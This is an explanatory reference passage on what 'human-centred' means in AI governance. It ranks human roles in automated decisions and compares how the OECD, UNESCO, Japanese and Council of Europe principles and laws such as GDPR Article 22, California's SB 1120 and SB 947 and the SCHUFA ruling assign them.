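# Human-centred principles in AI governance and the case for strong and weaker human roles

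## What does "human-centred" mean in AI policy, and how strong can a human role be?

Governments, international organisations, companies and researchers use "human-centred" (or "human-centric") to describe AI built around people's needs and rights. The term appears in national AI strategies, in ethics guidelines and throughout the European Union's AI policy. The systems it covers include software that public offices and firms use to decide, or help decide, who qualifies for a social benefit, who gets a job interview or a loan, and what illness a patient has.

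In AI policy, "human-centred" covers two separate requirements. The first is about purpose and says that AI should serve people's interests, rights and dignity, whoever or whatever makes the decision. The second is about procedure and says that people must have a stated role in how decisions are made. Many documents include both requirements, but meeting one does not meet the other.

### Purpose without procedure, and the reverse

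The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) clearly states the purpose sense, describing AI as "a tool that has to serve people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. This description assigns no role to humans, so a fully automatic system that left people better off would satisfy it. The Commission also asked for human oversight, but added in a footnote that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

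The usual example of the procedure sense is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether or not the decision is good for the person. A lender whose staff carefully considered and approved every overpriced loan would respect it, though the lender might still break other laws. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that software and a human reviewer may reach the same unfair result, such as excessive insurance, mortgage and loan costs.

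### How scholars define the term, and why they complain about it

Sigfrids and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, trace much of the confusion to the term's origins in product design. Human-centred design studies the people who use interactive systems in order to make those systems usable and useful. AI researchers in that tradition want systems that improve human performance and that people can understand and rely on. Policy writers adopted the term for a much broader purpose, mostly as a label for a set of ethical and human-rights principles. In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a Commission advisory panel, defined the human-centric approach as one that strives "to ensure that human values are central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, through respect for fundamental rights.

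Sigfrids and colleagues have three objections to this. First, calling citizens "users", a term from design, leaves out wider effects, such as those on working life, the environment and democracy. Second, rights are a minimum, so a system can respect all of them and still do little for human flourishing. Third, "human-centred" has no uniform definition, so officials struggle to put it into practice, which makes it easy for an organisation to cite the principle and change nothing. They propose adding the viewpoints of communities and of society as a whole, and involving affected people in decisions about AI. This too is a procedural demand, though an unusual one, because it gives people a say in whether and how an institution adopts a system but leaves open who decides any particular case.

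People who favour the human-centric approach also complain about its lack of definition. DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, by Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch, grew out of a project under a European Commission contract. It found that frameworks worldwide name human-centricity as their foundation without defining it. The study then sets out several meanings. In law, the approach is the EU's risk-based regulation; in ethics, it is a condition for human responsibility and trustworthy design; as a direction for AI, it puts human welfare ahead of a system's economic success. The list is a useful guide to EU policy, but it is closer to an inventory than a definition, and a reader could accept every item without learning whether a person has to approve a decision to refuse a loan.

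In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the introductory chapter of a handbook, Xu (2026) makes procedure part of what "human-centred" means. Xu wants AI developed for and with humans, so that it strengthens people instead of harming or replacing them, and insists that humans keep leadership and "ultimate authority" when they work with AI. That rules out a system nobody can overrule, but it leaves open how closely humans must be involved in individual decisions. A caseworker who signs every decision has ultimate authority, and so, on a fair reading, does a minister who never sees a case but can switch the system off. Xu comes closer to requiring a role like the caseworker's in a separate passage, saying that in many applications humans must retain the final decision-making power.

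### Five roles

Most of the vagueness goes away once a text has to specify what the person does. The roles below are listed from strongest to weakest. The ordering is this reference's own, not a legal classification.

| The person's role | What happens to the system's output | Nearest EU term |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decides | It serves as advice at most | Human in the loop |
| 2. Approves each output | It waits until the person approves it | Human in the loop |
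| 3. Supervises and can intervene | It takes effect unless the person steps in | Human on the loop |
| 4. Reviews on request | It takes effect, and a person looks again only if someone asks | None |
| 5. Sets the terms and answers for the result | It takes effect, within limits that people set beforehand | Human in command |

Deciding and approving are strong human roles, because nothing happens to anyone until a person has acted. The other three roles are weaker. "Weaker" describes the person's position and is not a criticism, since a weaker role may well be the right one.

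The EU terms in the last column come from the expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the European Commission repeated the definitions in 2019. Human in the loop means that people intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human in command, the widest term, means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

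These terms fit the scale only roughly. "In the loop" does not distinguish a person who decides from a person who approves, and writers use it differently. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), uses it for a person who validates or corrects the system's suggestion before anything happens. An article on welfare benefits in the barristers' magazine Counsel applies it to any automated decision process with some human input. The meaning of "on the loop" has also shifted. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses it for people who act mainly as supervisors and intervene only when necessary, with no mention of the design stage.

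"In command" is the hardest to place on the scale. The definition allows for people who set levels of human discretion or make sure that someone can override a single decision, so an organisation can be in command and still have staff approve every output. It is at the bottom of the scale because an organisation can also meet the definition when no one looks at individual cases.

Review on request is the only role on the scale that the affected person starts. It is familiar in law, although it has no "loop" term such as "human in the loop". The GDPR gives people who face certain solely automated decisions a right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome.

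### One benefit claim, five ways

A welfare agency might use a model to decide claims for a housing benefit. The model reads the application and the agency's records and returns "pay" or "refuse". The company that built the model is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The agency that uses it is the deployer. A caseworker whom the agency assigns to supervise, approve or review the model's outputs is an overseer, and the claimant is the affected person.

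If the caseworker decides, she reads the file, may consult the model's answer as she might a colleague's note, and reaches her own conclusion. Without the model, claims would take longer, but she would still settle them.

If she approves each output, the model drafts every decision and no letter goes out until she has agreed to it. This is formally close to deciding, and the two roles differ little in practice because, as the EDPS points out, a recommendation frames the choices of the person who receives it. A caseworker who sees "refuse" before she opens the file starts from the model's answer, whatever her formal role.

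Under supervision, the letters go out automatically. The caseworker monitors refusal rates, pulls out unusual cases and can halt a batch. The agency can also have the model refer doubtful claims to her. The EDPS recommends this for welfare systems when income records conflict with the claimant's declaration or hardship is undocumented. It cautions that such referrals are unreliable unless someone has built a mechanism for them.

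With review on request, a refusal stands until the claimant challenges it, and a caseworker opens the file only then. Some claimants will not understand the letter, or will not know that the decision was automated, and so may never challenge it.

In the weakest role, no official reviews individual claims. Senior staff decide which claims the model may handle, how many errors are tolerable and when to withdraw it, and they answer to courts and parliament for what it does. Such an arrangement is plausible. The guide from Services Australia, Australia's benefits agency, refers to section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets the Secretary, the head of the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

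An agency can give humans different roles for different decisions. It could let the model pay straightforward claims without a human check, require a caseworker's approval for each refusal, and offer review to everyone. The strong role would cover only the decisions most likely to hurt the claimant.

### Why an approver may matter less than a reviewer

A role's place on the scale shows what the person is supposed to do, but how much difference they make also depends on other things, most obviously timing. The EDPS says oversight during operation may be the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect, whereas a tenant who wins a review three months later may already have lost the flat.

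Human roles also differ in the share of cases a person sees. An approver sees all of them, a supervisor sees some, and a reviewer sees only those that claimants bring. Appeals rarely reveal errors in the claimant's favour, since few people challenge a payment they should not have received. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) partly addresses this by having auditors draw a fixed sample of logged decisions, such as 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

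Overseers also need authority. The checklist calls for their task description to include the power to override, along with a right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Poland's job centres lacked such backing. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but many could barely use this power. According to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government agreed to scrap the system after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

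Information and time matter just as much. An overseer who sees only the word "refuse" has nothing to check it against, so the checklist includes plain-language reasons for each decision. It also includes a maximum workload for each shift, so that overseers have time to review them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory overrule the system. The EDPS recounts that many processed the notices without proper review, because their employer's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

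Some invented figures for the housing benefit show how the ranking can flip. The number of wrongful refusals that people put right is roughly

wrongful refusals × share that a person sees × chance that the person spots and reverses the error.

Suppose the model wrongly refuses 60 claims in a month. An approver who handles 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She sees all 60 errors, but if she catches one in twenty, she corrects three. A reviewer with the full file, 45 minutes and the freedom to decide differently might get four in five right. If half of the 60 claimants appeal, the reviewer corrects 24. The approver corrects more errors only if fewer than one in sixteen appeal. These counts slightly understate the approver's value, because the three claimants she helps get their money without the wait that all 24 successful appellants face.

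The low catch rate in that example is an assumption, but automation bias, a known tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong, could produce it. When this happens, a person signs every decision but the model in effect makes them, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". The EDPS therefore says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is making the decisions on its own and design the oversight accordingly.

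## Which human-centred principles do ethics and policy documents adopt?

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies, and found the theme of human control of technology in 69% of them. It divided the theme into three principles: human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of automated decisions, and human control in general.

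These principles give people very different amounts of influence over decisions. With human review, the system decides first and a person reviews the decision afterwards, which is close to the fourth role on the scale in the previous section. That scale doesn't cover opting out, because the affected person makes that choice. For example, a claimant could refuse to have a model handle her claim, whatever role the agency gives its caseworkers. Human control in general could mean almost any role on the scale. A document with any one of the three principles counts towards the 69%, so the figure shows that the idea was popular by 2020 but not how many documents called for a person to make the decision.

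A count also gives a company's web page the same weight as an agreement between governments. This matters more now that a few texts have very wide support. According to the Netherlands Commission for UNESCO, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global agreement on human-centric AI in November 2021. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports in *Evolving with innovation* that 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, endorse its AI principles. The exact wording of such texts shows what governments have accepted better than another count would.

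### Five texts side by side

Three of the main texts date from the spring of 2019. The Japanese government formulated the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which contains its AI principles, followed in May, and ministers revised it in May 2024.

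The 193 states agreed on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). The newest text is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

The table gives the words in each text that come closest to assigning a person a role. The numbers stand for roles on the scale: a person decides (1), approves each output (2), supervises and can intervene (3), reviews on request (4), or sets the terms and answers for the result (5).

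| Text and date | Operative words | Place on the scale | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office of Japan, March 2019 | "people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it" | 5 | No |
| EU expert group, April 2019 | Oversight by a human in the loop, on the loop or in command | 1, 2, 3 or 5; the text does not choose | No |
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | "capacity for human agency and oversight", "in a manner appropriate to the context" | Any; the text does not choose | No |
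| UNESCO, 2021 | "final human determination should apply" to irreversible or life-and-death decisions | **Differs by use:** 1 or 2 for those decisions, 4 and 5 for others | No |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | "oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" | **Differs by use:** any role, with human review expected where the effect on rights is significant | Treaty, not in force as of September 2026 |

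All five documents call for some human role, but none requires a person to make or approve the decision in every use. UNESCO's text recommends that a person do so for one class of decisions. Japan's principles call only for people to decide how to use the system, and the other three documents don't specify the role.

### Oversight without a fixed role: the EU group and the OECD

The EU expert group treats human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as different ways to achieve oversight, and does not rank them. Other things being equal, however, it expects more testing and stricter governance when a person can exercise less oversight. A welfare agency could therefore let a model send out decisions on its own and still follow the guidelines, but it would have to do more checking beforehand than an agency whose caseworkers approve each decision.

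The OECD's wording is looser still. Its principles address "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including the organisations that deploy or operate it. These actors should respect the rule of law, human rights, and democratic and human-centred values. To do so, they should put in place mechanisms and safeguards, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", that suit the context and the state of the art.

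The words "such as" make human oversight an example of a safeguard. On a strict reading, a lender could claim to have followed the principle without appointing an overseer if it protected its customers by other means, for example by testing its model thoroughly and compensating anyone it wronged.

Two other passages make that reading harder to defend. The OECD says people harmed by a system's output should get enough information to challenge it, which requires some way to hear the challenge, though the OECD doesn't specify that a person must do so. It also calls for mechanisms "as appropriate" to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, and its background note to the 2024 revision adds that this should happen "by human interaction". That power applies to the whole system, so it is closer to the supervisor's role than to the approver's.

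Digital Policy Alert records that, in the revision, ministers also replaced the key phrase "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and changed the principle's title from "Human-centred values and fairness" to one that refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

The change in wording is weak evidence of a smaller human role, although the new phrase looks weaker because a person can oversee a process without determining its outcome. The old phrase did not require a person to approve each decision either, and the same revision strengthened the passage on overriding systems. The new phrase is also the name the EU expert group gave its first requirement in 2019, so ministers may simply have wanted to match common usage.

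The article *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that the Recommendation is "not legally binding". According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, whether and how far AI actors must comply with its principles depends on how each adhering state implements the text.

### People decide how to use AI: Japan, China and regional bodies

Japan's principles use the most emphatic verb of the five, since people "must" judge and decide. But the decision is about how to use AI, which is the human-in-command role. In the society the Cabinet Office of Japan hopes for, even if people can entrust complex processes to machines, they still have to set the objectives and answer the question "What are we using AI for?"

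The Japanese text focuses on the person using AI, who may not be the person affected by it. If an employer decided after careful thought to let a model reject job applicants, the employer would have judged and decided for itself, but the applicants would have had no part in the decision. Other parts of the text weigh against such a use. The government does not want a society in which people depend too much on AI, or in which AI controls human behaviour in an excessive pursuit of efficiency, and it says that AI must not infringe fundamental rights. These passages limit what the employer may do with the model, but they do not assign anyone at the company to read the rejected applications.

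Japanese guidance from the same year comes closer to addressing individual decisions. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Detailed Explanation on Key Points Concerning AI Utilization Principles* (2019) lists "Human intervention" as a key point under its principle of proper use, and asks users to try to use AI with a "proper assignment of roles between humans and AI systems". The principle itself leaves users to decide who does what.

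China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government expert committee issued in 2021, express a similar idea in firmer language. They call for people to have full power to make their own decisions, to be free to refuse an AI service or leave it at any time, and to be able to stop a system. They also call for AI to always remain under human control. Although "full power" could mean that a person makes every decision, the rights to leave a service or stop a system suggest a weaker human role, because they matter most when the system can act without waiting for approval. The norms combine the opt-out that Fjeld and colleagues counted with a form of human command.

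The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) describes its approach as people-centred, development-oriented and inclusive, so it is human-centred in the sense of purpose. India's *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list putting people first among their guiding ideas and include human oversight in it as a general principle. The voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is more specific. Organisations choose how closely to involve a person based on the likelihood and severity of harm, a method Singapore had already used. The options range from a human in the loop to a human out of the loop, so the guide openly accepts that some uses need no one to watch individual decisions.

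### The decisions that UNESCO reserves for people

Of the five bodies in the table, only UNESCO names a class of decisions that a person has to settle, namely those whose impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse and those that may involve life and death. A separate passage repeats the point about life and death in softer terms: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

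"Final human determination" calls for a strong human role but does not distinguish between deciding and approving. It covers both a doctor who forms her own view on whether to withdraw treatment and a doctor who reads a model's recommendation and confirms it.

UNESCO's concern with lasting harm suggests that the person must act before the decision takes effect, but the text doesn't say so explicitly. Someone could therefore argue that a later review meets the standard, since a reviewer also has the final word. This makes no sense for a truly irreversible decision, because the review would come too late to help. The argument is more plausible for decisions that are only difficult to reverse. For example, a court can return a child to her parents months after the authorities took her away, and its ruling would be both human and final.

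The harder problem is deciding which decisions the rule covers. An agency can reverse a refusal of housing benefit by paying the arrears, but this will not restore the tenant's flat if she has lost it in the meantime. UNESCO refers to the impact of the decision, which favours counting the eviction. On that reading, a person would have to approve many ordinary decisions about benefits, asylum and employment. However, the text limits the rule to decisions "understood to have" an impact that is hard to reverse, and does not specify whose understanding counts. An agency that never asked what happens to refused claimants could say that it had no such understanding.

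UNESCO accepts weaker roles for everything outside the class. People may choose to rely on AI because it works well, and may cede control to it "in limited contexts", but ultimate responsibility and accountability stay with them. UNESCO also includes the fifth role by asking states to ensure that legal and ethical responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. It adds the fourth role for decisions that affect someone's rights and freedoms. The affected person should be able to get the reasons and make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

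UNESCO's idea of human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. A parliamentary inquiry into a model used to assess benefits claims would therefore count as human oversight, even though the inquiry would not decide any individual claims.

UNESCO says no one should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and it makes no exception for systems with a person in charge. It also asks governments, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy when they make decisions. This research matters for UNESCO's rule on final human determination, because a person makes the final decision only in form if an AI recommendation largely steers them.

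### A treaty that encourages human oversight

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among the five. Article 8 obliges each state that joins to have adequate requirements for transparency and "oversight" that fit the context and the risks. The phrase "human oversight" does not appear in Articles 1 to 26, which contain the convention's main obligations.

In the convention's Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe (2024) gives "oversight" a wide meaning that can include laws, audits, certification, supervisory authorities, public consultation and education programmes. Many of these involve people, but none puts a person close to an individual decision. States are "encouraged" to ensure that AI systems have effective oversight mechanisms, including human oversight, but encouragement in an explanatory report is much weaker than a duty in an article of the convention.

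Article 15 gives affected people more protection. When an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, those people must have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights, in line with applicable international and domestic law. One example the Council of Europe gives is human oversight, which can mean that people review a decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

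The word "or" in that phrase makes approval in advance and review afterwards alternatives, although they are different roles on the scale. Review may come too late for a tenant who has already lost her flat.

Under Article 14, people must also receive enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed", and must have an effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities. This resembles review on request. In UNESCO's version, a member of staff at the company or public body should be able to correct the decision, whereas the convention can send the complainant to an outside authority. An outside authority is more independent, but it may also be slower and less familiar with the case.

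Earlier drafts came closer to naming a human role. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) reproduces a version in which one recital of the preamble has several bracketed options, including one that lists "human agency and oversight". The adopted preamble does not contain the phrase. Because the phrase was only one of several options, its absence shows that the negotiators chose other wording, but not necessarily that anyone opposed the idea.

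The convention is also limited in scope. It applies to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a state may apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It therefore excludes most decisions about the use of force, the clearest example of UNESCO's category of life-and-death decisions.

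The AI convention also does not yet fully bind anyone. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that it had still not entered into force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and only the EU had deposited its ratification. The signatories include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Signing has some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a state that has signed a treaty from doing anything that would defeat its object and purpose. A signatory would be unlikely to breach that duty just by giving its caseworkers a weaker role, since the AI convention accepts so many weaker roles.

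### What "appropriate to the context" does

Phrases such as "appropriate to the context" often make agreement possible. When the EU signed the convention, it already had a law restricting solely automated decisions, while the United States had no such general federal law. A clause requiring human approval would have forced the United States to change its law, but both could accept oversight that fits the context.

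According to the Council of Europe, the convention's drafters "purposefully" wrote the principles at a high level of generality so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. The drafters also assumed that states are best placed to make regulatory choices in light of their own legal, political and social conditions. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann praised the OECD's AI principles for "facilitating global policy interoperability", which means that different countries' policies can work together without being the same.

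The qualifying words have different effects, though, and some take away more than others:

- "In a manner appropriate to the context", in the OECD's passage on human agency and oversight, changes how an organisation meets an expectation that applies to it anyway.
- "As appropriate", in the OECD's passage on overriding systems, can also settle whether the organisation needs the mechanism at all.
- "Such as" and "for instance" turn a human role into an illustration, which leaves room for other safeguards.
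- "Significantly" and "substantially", in Articles 14 and 15 of the convention, set a threshold. Below it the specific duties do not arise, and the Council of Europe leaves it to each state to judge when a system has crossed it.
- "As a rule", in UNESCO's sentence on life and death, allows exceptions without naming any.

This leaves room for different practices. Suppose one welfare agency has a caseworker approve every refusal of housing benefit, while another sends refusals automatically and has a caseworker review them if the claimant objects. Both can say they have a capacity for human oversight that suits the context, as the OECD asks, and both can point to human review of the decision, before or after it takes effect, as the Council of Europe's example allows. UNESCO's rule may separate them. If a refusal counts as difficult to reverse, the first agency complies and the second probably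 doesn't. The agencies would then be arguing about how often refused claimants lose their homes, which is an empirical question, rather than about what "appropriate" means.

Some flexibility is unavoidable because the same principles have to cover both a spam filter and a model that ranks patients for organ transplants, and requiring a person to approve every blocked email would be absurd. But the OECD's text and the convention let the human role vary without saying which uses need which role. UNESCO offers a test based on whether a decision is reversible and whether it involves life and death, and ASEAN offers one based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Both tests are rough, and organisations will disagree about where a use falls, but claimants, journalists and regulators can still use them to check an organisation's choice.

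The most specific demand for a human decision is in a text that countries apply "on a voluntary basis", while the treaty's wording is among the loosest. Governments may find a precise sentence easier to accept when no one can enforce it. The GDPR is an exception, since it is binding and covers individual decisions more fully than the OECD's principles do. But the EU adopted it with its own legislature and courts in place, and a treaty open to countries on several continents has neither.

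The OECD's principles and the convention differ in who interprets their open wording. Under the OECD's principles, the organisation that runs the system usually judges first what its context requires, unless its government has passed a stricter rule. Under the convention, governments make that judgement, and other bodies can push them towards a shared interpretation. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's broad principles, including oversight, can guide the development of human rights standards.

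The convention also provides for a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, which can recommend how to interpret the text. Each state must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Portfolio points out that the conference could build common expectations over time, though it would not be a court and would have no power to punish. For example, it could recommend that when someone's home is at stake, a decision be reviewed before it takes effect. The conference cannot start work until the convention enters into force.

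## When does the law require a human to decide, and when only to take a meaningful part?

Statutes are enforceable, so legislators have had to be more exact than drafters of principles about what a person must do. They have mostly done this in two ways. Some laws require a strong human role by allowing only a person to make a particular decision, such as refusing to pay for an operation, though software can help with the work around it. Other laws restrict decisions that software makes alone. Under these, an organisation can either give a person a meaningful part in the decision, so that the restriction does not apply, or automate it fully and meet the law's conditions.

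### Decisions reserved for a person

California's 2024 law SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, clearly reserves a decision for humans. It covers utilisation review, in which a health insurer checks whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, quotes the central rule that a determination of medical necessity "shall be made only by" a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues. Insurers may not use AI to deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity.

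According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, insurers can still use AI tools that meet the law's requirements to perform review functions, as long as a qualified professional makes the actual decision. One requirement is that a tool must not rely solely on a group dataset, so it has to take account of the individual patient. A compliant tool could, for example, collect the patient's records and compare them with clinical guidelines. The California Department of Insurance calls such software "decision support tools" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025).

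The law is less clear about approvals. The bill text of *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) allows only a clinician to "deny or modify" a request for reasons of medical necessity. Its ban on AI covers denial, modification and delay, but not approval. An insurer could therefore argue that software may approve a routine scan without a clinician. However, the rule on who makes "a determination of medical necessity" is not limited to those acts, which favours the reading that approvals also need a clinician.

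Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, an article on a health technology vendor's site, describes similar rules in two other states. Washington's SB 5395 bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when a doctor seeks approval in advance. Only a licensed or qualified health professional may make the final adverse determination, though AI may assist if it accounts for the patient's clinical condition and someone reviews its performance periodically. Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to base their determinations on independent medical judgement rather than AI recommendations. That wording addresses a weakness in any rule that reserves a decision for a human, which is that a clinician can comply in form by copying the tool's answer. Independence is still hard to prove unless clinicians record their reasons.

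France is stricter with judges than California is with clinicians, who may read a tool's recommendation before deciding. Under Article 47 of the French data protection act, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not rest on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A judge may use software to search case law, but may not base a sentence on a personality score. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, cites the article as a ban on algorithmic decisions in the legal domain, which is a little broader than the article itself.

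### Firing decisions in California

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee from 1 July 2027. They may rely on it primarily if a human corroborates the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. These terms are more permissive than the ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone that CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described.

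AI may therefore score workers, recommend a dismissal and supply the main reason for it. The human's role is closest to approving, the second role on the scale in the first section, but it is a fairly weak version because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. In an example from the Dutch authority, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a person would quickly notice that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. A Californian reviewer who checked only the clock records would confirm the lateness and miss the appointment. The law lists better evidence, including personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the employer chooses what to use.

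If an employer "primarily relies" on a system, the corroboration duty applies, the employer must notify the employee in writing, and the employee has a right to a description of the data used. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over it. The legislature partly made up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

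The clause that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but omits termination. The June 2026 version, which Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) summarises, also covered deactivation, when a platform cuts off a worker's account. The legislature later removed the word from the main rules but apparently missed it here. A dismissal for poor performance is arguably disciplinary, so the clause may still cover most cases, but employers could argue that it excludes terminations.

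The law does not cover hiring. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says that a 2025 bill of the same name also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Newsom vetoed that bill, and HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The narrower law protects existing employees and leaves automated rejection of applicants to other rules, such as those on discrimination and privacy.

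### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR is the main example of a limit on solely automated decisions. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of housing benefit, which settles a legal entitlement. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone.

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) reports that EU data protection authorities, most scholars and two Dutch courts treat the article as a general prohibition on such decisions, although its wording as a right "not to be subject to" them might suggest that people have to object. Treating it as a prohibition protects claimants who do not know that software made the decision.

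The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision fully if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Even under an exception, decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, also require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in law for reasons of substantial public interest.

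Lazcoz and de Hert explain that a person must be in the loop where the prohibition applies. Where an organisation relies on the exceptions for contract or consent, they say, a person need only be available on request, because the minimum safeguards are the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

That list of safeguards does not apply to decisions authorised by law. The GDPR requires "suitable measures" for them without naming any, and national legislatures have chosen different ones. So a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software has a guaranteed right to human intervention, while a benefit claimant may have only the safeguards in national law. Welfare agencies are the most likely to depend on this exception, because a benefit is not a contract and consent means little when refusing means going without the money.

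One scholar whom Lazcoz and de Hert cite compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because it has so many exceptions. Its predecessor in a 1995 directive was rarely enforced and easy to circumvent, but regulators have used Article 22 somewhat more. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. Among other violations, Foodinho had relied on the contract exception without putting the required safeguards in place.

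### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

The word "solely" is a weak point in Article 22, because an organisation can have a person sign whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused one applicant after receiving a negative score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated this. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lenders made the decisions.

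The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could say it had not made one, and the lender could say a member of its staff had made it. The applicant would also have no one to ask for an explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duties on SCHUFA, which has that information.

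The ruling leaves several questions open. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", though a lender that weighs the score against income and savings, and sometimes lends despite a low score, presumably draws on it less. The ruling also concerned a company that processed people's data itself, so it does not clearly apply to a developer that sells software to a welfare agency to run on the agency's own records. Because the Court looked at the score, it did not have to say what the lender's staff would need to do for their part to count as meaningful.

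### The UK's rules, California's rules and a proposal to amend Article 22

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article prohibited organisations from letting software alone make significant decisions about people, with some exceptions. The new articles allow most such decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The tighter restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

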